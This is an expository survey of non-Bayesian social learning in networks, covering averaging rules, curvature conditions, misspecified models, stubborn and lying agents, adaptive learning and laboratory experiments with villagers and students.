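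2. The log-odds of h1 over h3 are the log-odds of h1 over h2 plus those of h2 over h3. This is true both before and after combining, so g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).
3. The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums, and monotonicity makes the weights positive.

A weighted sum of log-odds is geometric averaging, except that the weights need not yet sum to one.

Replacing the last property with separability leads to linear averaging instead. Separability means that an agent's new belief in a hypothesis depends only on the latest beliefs in that hypothesis. If a neighbor gives h1 a probability of 0.1, how the neighbor divides the other 0.9 doesn't affect the agent's new belief in h1. Since beliefs must sum to one, moving probability from h2 to h3 in a neighbor's belief can't change the total that the agent gives to the two. The agent's new belief must therefore again be a weighted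 sum, but of probabilities, possibly with a constant added.

The properties show that geometric averaging is closer to exact reasoning than the other rule is, but not that either rule leads to the truth. In some networks, exact agents can cancel repeated evidence by putting fixed weights on past reports. Those agents satisfy label neutrality, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and violate only imperfect recall.

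### Rules that amplify or dampen shared beliefs

A rule for combining beliefs is unanimous if an agent keeps its belief whenever all its neighbors share it. For linear and geometric averaging, this means that the weights sum to one.

A short calculation shows what happens otherwise. Suppose A and B from the running example combine log-odds, give both agents equal weight, and use weights that sum to c. Let M be the average of their log-odds of h1, the truth, over h3. B's coin gives no evidence about h3, so

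M(t + 1) = c × M(t) + X(t + 1)/2,

where X is the log-likelihood ratio of A's newest toss. A head adds 0.28 to M and a tail subtracts 0.35.

If c is 1.5 and A's first two tosses are tails, M falls to −0.35 and then to −0.87. Even if every later toss is a head, M keeps falling without limit, to −1.02, then −1.25, because multiplying by 1.5 now lowers M by more than a head can raise it. The probability that both agents end up certain that the true hypothesis is false is therefore at least 0.09.

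If c is 0.5, M cannot exceed 0.56, even if every toss lands heads. A's own log-odds stay below 0.84, so it never considers h1 more than 2.3 times as likely as h3.

This happens because a signal from k periods ago counts cᵏ times as much as a new one. If c is above one, the earliest signals dominate, and if c is below one, agents forget old evidence as fast as they gain new evidence. Molavi and colleagues extend this result to a much wider class of rules. They prove that amplifying rules lead everyone to a false hypothesis with positive probability, and that dampening rules leave everyone uncertain forever.

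Amplification can come from the natural mistake of treating sources as independent. Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin described agents who make this mistake and therefore add up log-odds with weights of one. If A and B added log-odds this way in every period, c would be 2.

Agents can still learn the truth despite small departures from unanimity, if these fade fast enough. *Supplement to “A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning”* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018) extends the result for geometric averaging to weights that sum to one only in the limit. The total weight on all signals must grow without bound, and the share of any single signal must shrink at least as fast as some power of 1/t. Sums of 1 + 1/(2t) meet both conditions. Sums of 1 + 2/t fail the second, because the first period's signals would keep about half of the total weight forever.

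### Logarithmic curvature

Unanimity alone isn't enough. To find out what else matters, Molavi and colleagues consider rules that apply one function ψ to everyone's beliefs in a hypothesis, do the same for each other hypothesis, and then rescale. Power means are the standard example:

ψ(x₁, …, xₙ) = (a₁x₁ᵏ + … + aₙxₙᵏ)^(1/k),

where the weights a sum to one. The linear mean has k = 1, the harmonic mean has k = −1, and the geometric mean is the limit as k tends to zero.

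When agents disagree, these rules differ in which agents have the most influence. Agent j's influence is the percentage by which ψ rises when j's belief rises by one percent. For example, two agents with equal weights might have beliefs of 0.01 and 0.5 in some hypothesis.

| Mean | k | Combined belief before rescaling | Influence of the doubter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.020 | 98% |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.071 | 50% |
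| Linear | 1 | 0.255 | 2% |

Logarithmic curvature measures how one neighbor's influence changes when another neighbor's belief rises. If eⱼ is the influence of neighbor j and eₗ that of neighbor l, it is

κ = −(∂eⱼ/∂ log xₗ) / (eⱼ × eₗ).

For a power mean, κ equals k everywhere. Positive curvature pulls the result toward the neighbors most convinced of a hypothesis, and negative curvature toward those who doubt it most.

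Molavi and colleagues prove that if all rules are unanimous and their curvature stays between −1 and 1, everyone in a strongly connected network with global identifiability learns the truth. The harmonic and linear means are at the two ends of this interval. In some cases with curvature below −1, everyone may become certain of a false hypothesis, and in some cases with curvature above 1, agents almost never learn the truth.

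The counterexamples in the supplement use a network where everyone hears everyone and only one agent receives informative signals. In an example with ten such agents and two hypotheses, every agent has a weight of 0.1 and the informed agent's signals are right 70 percent of the time. After combining their beliefs, all agents share the same log-odds of the truth. The table shows how far these log-odds move per period on average, depending on what the agents already believe.

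| k | Almost certain of the false hypothesis | Almost certain of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.055 | 0.171 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0.004 | 0.070 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.171 | −0.055 |

If k is −3, an unlucky start can bring the group close to certainty in the false hypothesis, and the evidence then tends to push it further in that direction. If k is 3, the group can't stay close to certainty in the truth, because one misleading signal lowers its confidence by more than several correct signals can restore. The harmonic and linear means narrowly avoid both problems.

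Agents can still learn the truth when the curvature is outside the interval. When k is −3 or 3 and signals are only slightly informative, the counterexamples require the informed agent to have less than two thirds of the weight.

Inside the interval, a unanimous rule never gives a value above the linear mean or below the harmonic mean with the same weights. The proof needs both limits:

- Because of the upper limit, an agent's combined beliefs sum to at most one before rescaling, so rescaling never lowers its belief in the truth.
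- Because of the lower limit, one divided by the combined belief in the truth is at most the weighted average of the same quantity for the agents it hears.

Bayes' rule leaves this quantity unchanged on average. For A, it starts at 3 and becomes 2.57 after a head or 4 after a tail, so its expected value is still 0.7 × 2.57 + 0.3 × 4 = 3. The quantity's average across the network, weighted by each agent's long-run influence, therefore never rises in expectation. This prevents any agent's belief in the truth from tending to zero, and the rest of the proof resembles the one for linear averaging.

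### How quickly attention to neighbors may fade

Agents may rely less on their neighbors as they gain experience. Molavi and colleagues let the weights on neighbors shrink over time at a common rate. Under linear or geometric averaging, everyone still learns the truth if these weights shrink more slowly than 1/t, for example as 1/√t. In that case, geometric averaging also makes belief in false hypotheses shrink exponentially. The rate is the usual influence-weighted average of KL divergences, except that influence may now vary over time.

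If attention fades much faster, too little evidence may reach the agents who need it. Suppose A has evidence against a false hypothesis, B has none, and each gives the other a weight of about 1/t^α under geometric averaging. A's log-odds grow roughly in proportion to t. In period t, B adds a fraction 1/t^α of A's log-odds to its own, a gain of about t^(1−α). B's total gain grows roughly like t^(2−α) if α is between 1 and 2, but stays finite if α is above 2. If α is 1.5, for example, B's log-odds grow like √t, so B learns the truth, but more slowly than exponentially.

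Each further step between an agent and the evidence makes the requirement stricter. If a third agent hears the evidence only through B, its log-odds grow like t^(3−2α), so α must be below 1.5. Molavi and colleagues prove a general version of this for geometric averaging. Let δ be the network's diameter, the number of links between the two agents who are farthest apart. If α is above 1 + 1/δ, there are signals for which some agents remain uncertain forever, even though the group has enough evidence. The threshold is 2 when everyone hears everyone, but only about 1.17 in the one-way ring of seven agents, whose diameter is six. The result is only a partial converse because, in most networks, it leaves open what happens when α is between 1 and the threshold.

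### Agents with different and changing rules

People in the same group may combine opinions in different ways, and they may change how they do it. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, prove that everyone still learns the truth under these conditions:

- Every rule is smooth, monotone and unanimous, belongs to the class described above, and has a curvature between −1 and 1.
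- The network is fixed and strongly connected, and attention to neighbors fades more slowly than 1/t, if at all.
- Global identifiability holds, every signal is possible under every hypothesis, and signals are independent over time and across agents.
- All agents start with full-support priors.

The schedule of rules must also be fixed in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover agents who change their rules in response to what others tell them. Oukaci and colleagues think independence across agents is probably unnecessary, since they use it only once in the proof.

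Their proof also replaces a step in the 2018 proof for linear averaging that they consider mistaken. The earlier proof takes an agent's belief in the truth out of an expected value because this belief stays above some positive level. That level depends on which signals occur, so the proof can't treat it as a constant. The new proof keeps the belief inside the expected value until the last step.

To study the speed of learning, Oukaci and colleagues show that each of these rules is equivalent to geometric averaging with weights that depend on the current beliefs. An agent's log-odds are therefore a weighted average of the log-odds it hears, plus its own newest evidence. In any period, the highest log-odds in the network can't rise by more than the largest log-likelihood ratio any agent receives in that period. So the rejection rate is at most the expected value of that largest log-likelihood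 ratio.

For A and B against h3, the larger ratio is 0.56 after A tosses a head. After a tail it is zero, because B's coin never gives evidence about h3. A head has probability 0.7, so the bound is 0.7 × 0.56, or 0.39. This is more than twice the 0.184 for an observer who sees both coins. Oukaci and colleagues could not show that the bound is tight, and they expect that someone can improve it.

The bound comes from averaging, although it has been interpreted as a limit set by the information in the group. If a thousand agents had coins like A's, the bound would be about 0.56, while an observer who added up all their evidence would gain 184 per period.

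### When one uninformed agent slows everyone down

The paper shows that a single agent with no evidence against a false hypothesis can make the whole network learn more slowly than exponentially. This requires that all agents use power means with k above some fixed positive number, such as the linear mean, and that their attention to neighbors fade to zero.

For example, suppose A and B average linearly and each gives the other a weight of 0.5/√t. B has no evidence of its own against h3, so in each period it keeps at least a fraction 1 − 0.5/√t of its belief in h3, and that belief can't shrink faster than roughly exp(−√t). A has evidence against h3, but it adds a fraction of B's belief to its own in every period, so its belief in h3 can't shrink much faster than B's. After 10,000 periods, both would still give h3 a probability of at least around exp(−100), compared with about exp(−920) under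 geometric averaging.

This situation is common in the problems that networks are supposed to solve, because if no agent can learn the truth alone, every agent is uninformed about at least one false hypothesis.

The result doesn't extend to geometric averaging, where the rejection rate stays positive as long as attention fades more slowly than 1/t. It also doesn't apply if agents keep paying attention. If B always gave A a weight of one half, B's belief in h3 could halve in every period, which is fast enough for exponential learning. Even with nine uninformed members, the linear group of ten in the earlier table also learns exponentially, though at a rate of only 0.004.

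With negative curvature, the speed of learning depends instead on the best-informed agent. Under the harmonic mean, B's combined belief in h3 is at most A's belief divided by the weight that B gives A. If that weight is 0.5/√t, dividing by it raises the bound by a factor of 2√t, which is very small compared with the effect of the evidence that A accumulates. Oukaci and colleagues prove that if all agents use power means with k between −1 and some fixed negative number, and attention falls to zero more slowly than 1/t, everyone's rejection rate is at least the largest KL divergence of any single agent. For A and B, this is 0.184 against both false hypotheses, the same guarantee as for the minimum rule. Among power means, the harmonic mean has the best guarantee, but this doesn't prove that it is always the fastest.

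Oukaci and colleagues also simulated a committee that assesses whether a project is viable. Two engineers have good evidence about technical problems, two economists have equally good evidence about costs, and two managers have weak evidence about both. The project is viable. All members hear each other, and attention fades as 1/t^0.3. Either all six average beliefs geometrically, or the engineers use the harmonic mean, the economists the geometric mean and the managers the linear mean. They ran each version 300 times, with and without switching everyone to the harmonic mean in period 10.

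The average belief in the truth approached one in all four versions, and doubt fell faster after the switch. This fits the theory, since the average KL divergence against each false hypothesis is about 0.12, while it is 0.34 for the best-informed members. Without the switch, doubt also fell faster in the committee with mixed rules than in the one that used only geometric averaging. But the simulation measured confidence and not the probability of error.

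## What happens when the assumptions fail

The learning theorems assume correct likelihoods, honest reports, a truth that never changes, and a network in which evidence can reach everyone. When one of these assumptions fails, agents may stay uncertain, disagree forever, or all become certain of something false.

### Wrong likelihoods

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so an agent can become certain of a hypothesis that fits its signals badly. Suppose agent A's coin is actually fair. No hypothesis on A's list implies this, since the chance of heads is 0.7 under h1 and h2 and 0.4 under h3. On average, a toss now changes A's log-odds of h3 over h1 by

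0.5 × log(0.4/0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.067.

A therefore becomes certain of h3, just as it would if h3 were true. The 0.067 is the difference between the fair coin's KL divergence from the distribution implied by h1 (0.087) and its divergence from the one implied by h3 (0.020). Robert Berk proved in 1966 the general result that a single agent's belief concentrates on whichever hypotheses in its prior have the smallest KL divergence from the actual distribution. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* explains that this also holds when the agent's prior rules out the truth.

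If two hypotheses fit equally well, the belief may never settle. For A this happens when the coin's chance of heads is about 0.553. The log-odds then have no trend, and A keeps swinging between near-certainty that h3 is true and near-certainty that it is false.

A could discover the problem by checking its forecasts. If h3 were true, about 40 percent of the tosses would be heads, but A sees 50 percent. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models* (2019) builds a similar check into the learning rule. Agents are unsure of their likelihoods, and they score each hypothesis separately instead of dividing a total belief of one among them. With enough prior data about the likelihoods, the score of a hypothesis that fits every agent's signals grows like a power of time. If the hypothesis conflicts with even one agent's signals, its score shrinks exponentially. The agents can conclude only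 that a hypothesis is consistent with the evidence so far, because a new agent's signals might still refute it.

Another option is to stop looking for a single best hypothesis. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies a rule under which an agent can learn as if it had also considered every mixture of its hypotheses. For the fair coin, the best mixture puts one third of the weight on a 0.7 chance of heads and two thirds on a 0.4 chance, which gives the correct forecast of 0.5. According to the paper, though, such an agent doesn't always learn better than a Bayesian one.

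### Which hypothesis a network selects

Nedić and colleagues extend Berk's result to agents who use geometric averaging and have equal influence. The group settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence summed over all agents. The result requires that no single signal can rule out a hypothesis.

In one example, two agents take noisy measurements of different quantities, whose true values are 1 and 2. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, so the KL divergence is half the squared difference between the true and predicted values. None of the three hypotheses is correct.

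| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for agent 1 (true value 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Agent 1's KL divergence | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Prediction for agent 2 (true value 2) | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent 2's KL divergence | 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | 2.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Agent 1 can't choose between the first two hypotheses and agent 2 can't choose between the last two, but together they select the second hypothesis. This resembles global identifiability, except that the group finds the best available hypothesis instead of a true one.

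If agents have unequal influence, the group converges on the hypothesis that minimizes the influence-weighted average of their KL divergences. The weights can change which hypothesis this is when the likelihoods are wrong, but not when they are correct, because the true hypothesis then has a divergence of zero for every agent.

*Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) gives an example of two communities trying to find out whether a vaccine works. In both, 70 percent of people are vaccinated, and 60 percent of severe cases occur among the unvaccinated. The vaccine therefore prevents about 71 percent of severe disease. Community 1 expects the unvaccinated to make up 70 percent of severe cases if the vaccine is effective and 30 percent if it isn't. Community 2 expects 95 percent and 20 percent.

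Neither community's likelihoods match the data, but only Community 2 draws the wrong conclusion. By its standards, each severe case in a vaccinated person is 16 times more likely if the vaccine is ineffective, while each case in an unvaccinated person is less than five times more likely if it is effective. The average evidence per case, as log-odds in favor of effectiveness, is

- Community 1: 0.6 × log(0.70/0.30) + 0.4 × log(0.30/0.70) ≈ 0.17
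- Community 2: 0.6 × log(0.95/0.20) + 0.4 × log(0.05/0.80) ≈ −0.17.

If Community 1 has 90 percent of the influence, the weighted average is about 0.14, and both communities become certain that the vaccine works. If Community 2 has 90 percent, the same data give an average of about −0.14, and both become certain that it doesn't.

Agents can limit the damage from a faulty source of evidence if they also have better ones. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Multiview Observations* (Sui, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who receive several types of signal, such as the leaves and trunk of a tree they want to identify. Each agent keeps a separate belief for each type and averages these beliefs geometrically with one another and with its neighbors' beliefs. This works like a larger network with one copy of each agent for every type of signal. A copy's influence is the agent's influence times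 the weight on that type. Suppose leaves add an average of 0.184 per period to the log-odds of the truth, while trunks subtract an average of 0.1 because the agents' model of them is wrong. With equal weights, the net effect is 0.042 in favor of the truth, so the group still learns it. If trunks had more than about 65 percent of the weight, the group would become certain of the false hypothesis.

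### When agents share how they read the evidence

In most models, agents share their beliefs but not their likelihoods. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides let them share both. In every period, each agent takes separate geometric averages of its neighbors' likelihoods and beliefs for each hypothesis, then uses the averaged likelihoods to update on its newest signal. A neighbor's influence on an agent's likelihoods can differ from its influence on the agent's beliefs, because people may adopt someone's way of reading the evidence without trusting that person's conclusions.

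The agents' likelihoods converge to a shared set, which depends most on the agents with the most influence in the network for sharing likelihoods. From then on, the group learns what a single Bayesian agent with these likelihoods would learn from a pooled distribution of everyone's signals. An agent's influence over beliefs determines only how much its signals count in the pool, so this influence has no effect on the outcome if all agents have the same signal distribution, as in the vaccine example.

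The table shows the average evidence per period for the vaccine's effectiveness. In each row, the dominant community has 90 percent of the influence.

| Dominant in beliefs | Dominant in likelihoods | Sharing beliefs only | Sharing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 2 | Community 1 | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| Community 1 | Community 2 | 0.14 | −0.12 |

No one reports false data in either row. In the first row, sharing likelihoods leads the population to the correct conclusion, because Community 2, which still has the most influence on beliefs, now interprets its own data by a standard close to Community 1's. In the second row, Community 1 adopts Community 2's demanding standard, and everyone concludes that a vaccine that prevents most severe disease doesn't work.

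Sharing likelihoods can do harm even if every agent starts with correct ones. Suppose the vaccine is effective in both communities but works better in Community 2. The unvaccinated make up 50 percent of severe cases in Community 1 and 95 percent in Community 2, as each community expects if the vaccine is effective. If the communities share only beliefs, they learn the truth. Suppose they share likelihoods too, with Community 1 dominating in beliefs and Community 2 in likelihoods. Under the shared likelihoods, the evidence favors effectiveness only if the unvaccinated make up at least 62 percent of severe cases. The pooled figure is 54.5 percent, so both communities become certain that the vaccine doesn't work. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that when everyone's likelihoods for the true hypothesis are correct, sharing them never enables a group to learn a truth it would otherwise have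 missed.

The group's confidence does not show whether sharing helped. In another version of the example, the two communities face objectively different situations, so neither conclusion is right for both. When they share only beliefs, they slowly become certain that the vaccine works, at a rate of about 0.03 per period. When they also share likelihoods, they become certain that it does not work, about ten times faster.

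These results depend on the strong assumption that agents revise their likelihoods only by talking and never by comparing them with data. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides acknowledge that people who repeatedly see their expectations fail may change them, which might correct some misreadings.

### Small mistakes about other people

For a single agent with a continuous range of hypotheses, a slightly wrong model usually leads to a slightly wrong conclusion. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, show that when agents learn from one another's actions, a slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong conclusion.

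In one model, each member of a large population gets one private signal about something such as the quality of a product. In every later period, each agent meets another at random and sees whether that agent buys it. Purchases depend on taste as well as on beliefs about quality. If agents know how tastes vary in the population, they all learn the true quality. But for any quality level, an arbitrarily small mistake about how tastes vary can make everyone certain of that level, whatever the true quality is.

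A simplified version, in which quality ranges from 0 to 1, shows why. If everyone believed the quality was q, a share 0.2 + 0.6q of them would buy the product. The agents slightly underestimate how many people would always buy or never buy, so they think the share would be 0.19 + 0.62q. This estimate is never off by more than one percentage point.

1. Suppose quality is 0.9 and the initial signals have led everyone to believe this. The agents expect 74.8 percent to buy, but only 74.0 percent do.
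2. They look for the quality that would explain 74.0 percent. Solving 0.19 + 0.62q = 0.74 gives 0.887, so they lower their estimate.
3. Because they now think less of the product, fewer of them buy it, and the share again falls short of what they expect. They lower their estimate again.
4. After 100 rounds the estimate is about 0.515, and it tends to 0.5, the only quality at which expected and actual purchases agree.

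If the true quality were 0.1, the estimate would rise to 0.5 in the same way. The agents' private signals affect where the estimate starts but not where it ends, because later purchases depend on the true quality only through the buyers' beliefs. Frick and colleagues prove that beliefs in the full model, where each agent sees just one action per period, eventually follow nearly the same process.

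Different mistaken assumptions lead to different wrong beliefs. For example, suppose agents judge a product's quality from recommendations but slightly underestimate the number of fake recommenders, who praise it whatever its quality. The agents always see more praise than they expect, so they keep raising their estimates until everyone is certain that the product has the highest possible quality.

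Frick and colleagues identify several things that help:

- Repeated private signals give agents evidence that depends directly on the truth. A small mistake about others then causes only a small error, although if the signals are weak, the mistake must be very small.
- A short list of hypotheses makes small discrepancies harmless. If agents in the example considered only the qualities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, they would stay at 0.9, because 0.8 would explain the purchases even worse. With steps of 0.01, they would drift down to about 0.65.
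- Agents who know both the distribution of tastes and the exact share of mistaken agents learn the truth, and their actions help the others come close to it. But if they are even slightly wrong about that share, a small mistake by the others can again lead everyone to the same false belief.

The second point could be a reason for a central bank or a consumer agency to publish less detailed information. Less detail limits how much people can learn, but it also makes what they learn less sensitive to their mistakes about one another.

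In a different setting, agents with approximately correct models learn the truth with probability one, as Bohren and Hauser (2021) prove in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*. Their agents act once each, in sequence, and see all earlier actions. There are two hypotheses, and for each one, some action is more likely if that hypothesis is true than if it is false, however confident the agents already are. This holds, for example, if a few agents ignore the others and act only on their own signals. The actions therefore keep providing new evidence, unlike in the product example.

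Larger mistakes can still prevent learning. In one of Bohren and Hauser's examples, partisan agents read every signal as more favorable to one hypothesis than it is. If the other hypothesis is true, agents learn it when this bias is mild, never settle on either hypothesis when it is moderate, and become certain of the false one when it is severe. Impartial agents who don't know about the bias reach the same long-run outcome as the partisans, because they take the partisans' actions at face value. In a numerical version, sufficiently severe bias prevents learning when only half of agents are impartial, but when 80 percent are, everyone learns the truth however biased the rest are.

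The same framework gives a threshold for how much agents can underestimate copying among earlier agents before learning can fail. In one example, 30 percent of agents act only on their own signals. If the others think this share is above 48 percent, they treat too many actions as independent evidence and may become certain of a false hypothesis.

Agents with different models can also become certain of opposite hypotheses after seeing the same actions. Bohren and Hauser point out that such errors are harder to correct than an ordinary information cascade, which one public signal can break. With these errors, agents grow more confident over time, so the longer an error lasts, the stronger the evidence needed to reverse it.

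### One-way influence and fixed opinions

If the network is not strongly connected, some agents can influence others without ever hearing from them. *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs* (2016) gives the example of celebrities on Twitter, who have many followers but pay attention to few of them.

Suppose two groups, P and Q, hear nobody outside their own group. P becomes certain of h1 and Q of h2, which can happen if they observe different situations. A follower whose own signals are uninformative gives weights of 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to P and 0.2 to Q. Under linear averaging, its long-run belief x in h1 satisfies x = 0.5x + 0.3, so x is 0.6. Another such follower, with weights of 0.5 on itself, 0.1 on P and 0.4 on Q, ends up at 0.2. The two followers disagree forever, even though both listen to the same groups.

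Under geometric averaging, the first follower becomes certain of one hypothesis. If P's log-odds of h1 over h2 rise by D(P) per period and Q's fall by D(Q), the follower's log-odds change in the long run by 0.6 × D(P) − 0.4 × D(Q) per period. The follower therefore sides with Q if Q's evidence grows more than 1.5 times as fast as P's. The follower's own signals can't change this, because each signal loses half its weight in every later period. Their combined effect doesn't grow, while the groups' log-odds grow without limit.

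Salami, Ying and Sayed (2018), in *Belief Control Strategies for Interactions over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, study how far influential agents can control their followers' beliefs. They develop procedures that lead followers to adopt chosen beliefs regardless of what they observe. The network's structure can limit this control. If one follower hears only itself and another follower, linear averaging gives both the same long-run belief, so no strategy can make their long-run beliefs differ.

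Stubborn agents, who never change their beliefs, have a similar effect. Suppose four agents stand in a line. The one at the left end always gives a hypothesis a probability of 0, and the one at the right end always gives it 1. The two in the middle receive no signals, and each repeatedly adopts the average of its two neighbors' beliefs. Their beliefs settle at 1/3 and 2/3.

A stubborn agent can prevent learning even with a moderate opinion. Under geometric averaging, a neighbor who always considers h1 and h3 equally likely weakens the effect of A's evidence in every period, even if A gives that neighbor little weight. If h1 is true and the weight is 0.1, A's log-odds of h1 over h3 fluctuate around 1.65, or odds of about 5.2 to one, however long A keeps tossing.

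Under the minimum rule, a stubborn neighbor who gives every hypothesis a fixed positive probability can't stop the other agents from adopting ever lower beliefs in the false ones. If those agents still form a strongly connected network and have enough evidence between them, they learn the truth. But the rule doesn't protect against a neighbor who reports a probability of zero for the truth.

### False reports

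A dishonest agent can do more damage than a stubborn one because it can choose a new report each period. Under geometric averaging, a liar with a weight of 0.1 could lower A's log-odds by 10 in one period by reporting log-odds of −100. A would need about 54 periods of its own tosses, on average, to make up for this.

Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya proposed a defense that works even if agents don't know who is lying, as long as they know there are at most f liars. For each pair of hypotheses, an agent sorts the log-odds it hears, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest with its own. If f is 1 and the reports are −50, 2.1, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.4, the agent discards −50 and 3.4. A liar could avoid being discarded by reporting a less extreme number, such as 2.5, but that would do little harm because any false report that survives falls between two honest ones.

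Agents that trim extreme reports also discard honest ones, and the best-informed neighbor often has the most extreme report. If only one agent has evidence against h3, its listeners may drop its report every time. Trimming therefore works only if several agents have evidence about each pair of hypotheses and the network has enough links to carry that evidence.

If up to f agents may lie, agents who lack the evidence to distinguish two hypotheses can learn which is true only if at least 2f + 1 agents have that evidence. Suppose f is 1 and only two agents have evidence about h3. If one says that h3 is true and the other says that it is false, a listener without evidence cannot tell which one is lying. If a third agent also has evidence, the listener can believe the majority, because at most one of the three is lying.

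Su and Vaidya's condition on the network allows for the reports that agents discard. It applies to every network that can be left after removing the liars and then up to f of each honest agent's remaining incoming links. Each such network must contain exactly one group of agents that hears from nobody outside it and can reach everyone else. That group must have enough evidence to distinguish the true hypothesis from every false one.

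Mitra, Richards and Sundaram add trimming to their minimum rule. Agents drop the most extreme reports about each hypothesis before they take the minimum, so a few liars can no longer make them reject the true hypothesis by reporting zero belief in it. For every pair of hypotheses, any set of agents who can't distinguish the two must include at least one who hears from 2f + 1 or more agents outside the set. Even if f of these are lying and the agent discards f honest reports, the evidence still reaches it. That agent can then pass the evidence on, and the same argument applies to the rest of the set.

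In the running example, A and B can learn the true hypothesis only if neither lies. If everyone hears everyone, tolerating one liar takes six agents, three with coins like A's and three with coins like B's, and tolerating two liars takes ten.

### A truth that changes

Accumulated evidence slows an agent's adjustment when the true hypothesis changes. Suppose h1 is true for 1,000 periods and then h3 becomes true. At that point, A's log-odds of h1 over h3 are about 184. Tosses now lower them by 0.192 per period on average, so A needs about 957 periods to return to even odds, almost as long as h1 was true. If the change came after 10,000 periods, A would need about 9,570.

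Bordignon, Matta and Sayed proposed adaptive social learning to solve this problem. Agents discount their old log-odds by a fixed fraction δ in every period before they add new evidence, and then average geometrically as usual. For A alone, one version of the rule is

L(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × L(t) + X(t + 1),

where L is the log-odds of h1 over h3 and X is the log-likelihood ratio of the newest toss. While h1 is true, L fluctuates around 0.184/δ instead of growing forever. The table shows the effect of δ after h1 has been true for a long time. In the last row, where A discounts nothing, this means 1,000 periods.

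| δ | Average log-odds of h1 over h3 | Chance that A favors h3 while h1 is true | Periods to even odds after a change to h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 9% | 6 |
| 0.05 | 3.7 | 3% | 13 |
| 0.01 | 18.4 | less than 0.001% | 67 |
| 0 | 184 | practically zero | 957 |

An agent who discounts old evidence never learns the truth in the sense of the theorems, because its belief in the true hypothesis doesn't tend to one. At any time, it has some chance of favoring a false hypothesis. Reducing δ lowers this chance much faster than it lengthens the response time. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 makes A about five times slower to respond and thousands of times less likely to be wrong at a given moment. Bordignon, Matta and Sayed prove that in networks, too, when δ is small, the response time grows in proportion to 1/δ while the error probability shrinks exponentially in 1/δ.

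The best choice of δ depends on how often the truth changes. If the truth changed every 50 periods, an agent with δ = 0.01 would typically keep favoring the old truth for 20 to 25 periods after each change. With δ = 0.05, the agent would typically switch to the new one after about 12 periods and then be right most of the time until the next change.

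## Experiments with people

Experiments can show how people combine their own evidence with what they learn from others, which theorems take as given. Most use a version of the same task. The experimenter randomly picks one of two urns that contain different shares of red balls. Each participant privately sees one ball from that urn, guesses which urn it is, and guesses again after seeing some of the other participants' guesses. Correct guesses earn money. Because the experimenter knows which color each participant saw, they can work out what an exact Bayesian agent or an averaging agent would have guessed in that participant's place.

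Choi, Gale and Kariv tested social learning in groups of three in 2005. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) report in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* that a Bayesian model fitted the behavior well once it allowed for random mistakes. Exact Bayesian reasoning is much harder in larger groups, so later experiments tested whether people in them use a simpler method.

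### Networks that tell the models apart

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) ran an experiment with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City. Participants played in groups of seven on three different networks. Each saw a map of the whole network and one ball from a bag, which matched the bag's majority color with probability 5/7. They guessed the majority color over six rounds on average, and could always look up their neighbors' earlier guesses.

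Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared Bayesian reasoning with a simpler alternative, a majority version of DeGroot's rule in which agents adopt the most common guess among themselves and their neighbors in the previous round. Bayesian and DeGroot agents both follow their own signal in round one and the local majority in round two, so only later rounds can distinguish them. The researchers chose networks where the two models' predictions for those later rounds differ as much as possible.

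A clan is a group whose members each have at least as many links inside the group as outside it. If all members follow the majority rule and ever agree, they never change their guess again. Suppose three people are all linked to one another, and each has two neighbors outside the group. Once the three agree, each counts three guesses for the shared opinion, including their own, and at most two against it, so they keep that opinion even if it is wrong. The chance that all three start with wrong signals is (2/7)³, or about 2.3 percent.

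Another useful feature is a pair of neighbors in which one hears everyone the other hears, and more people. If all agents apply Bayes' rule exactly, the less informed neighbor should copy the better informed one's previous guess from round three on. The better informed neighbor should ignore the other's guesses after the first, since they contain nothing new.

The table shows how often participants did things that exact Bayesian agents would never do. The first two rows rely on everyone in the group being exact, while the last two hold even if an exact agent knows that some of the others are not.

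| | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays with a wrong guess that exact agents would have given up | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A less informed participant fails to copy the better informed neighbor | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A participant responds to a neighbor who can't know anything new | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| A participant has enough information to know the majority of all signals but later guesses against it | 94.5% | 60.0% |

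Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated which mixture of exact Bayesian agents and majority followers best explains all the guesses. The estimated share of exact agents was 10 percent for the villagers and 50 percent for the students.

These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 13 percentage points for the villagers and 18 for the students. Two standard errors either side of the estimates gives a range of 0 to 36 percent for the villagers and about 13 to 87 percent for the students. The difference between the two groups is less than two standard errors. A second method, based on individual guesses instead of whole games, gave 10 percent for the villagers and 40 percent for the students, with a standard error of 27 points for the students. The model also has only two types, so it counts anyone who reasons in a third way as one or the other. About 13 percent of second-round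 guesses were inconsistent with both types.

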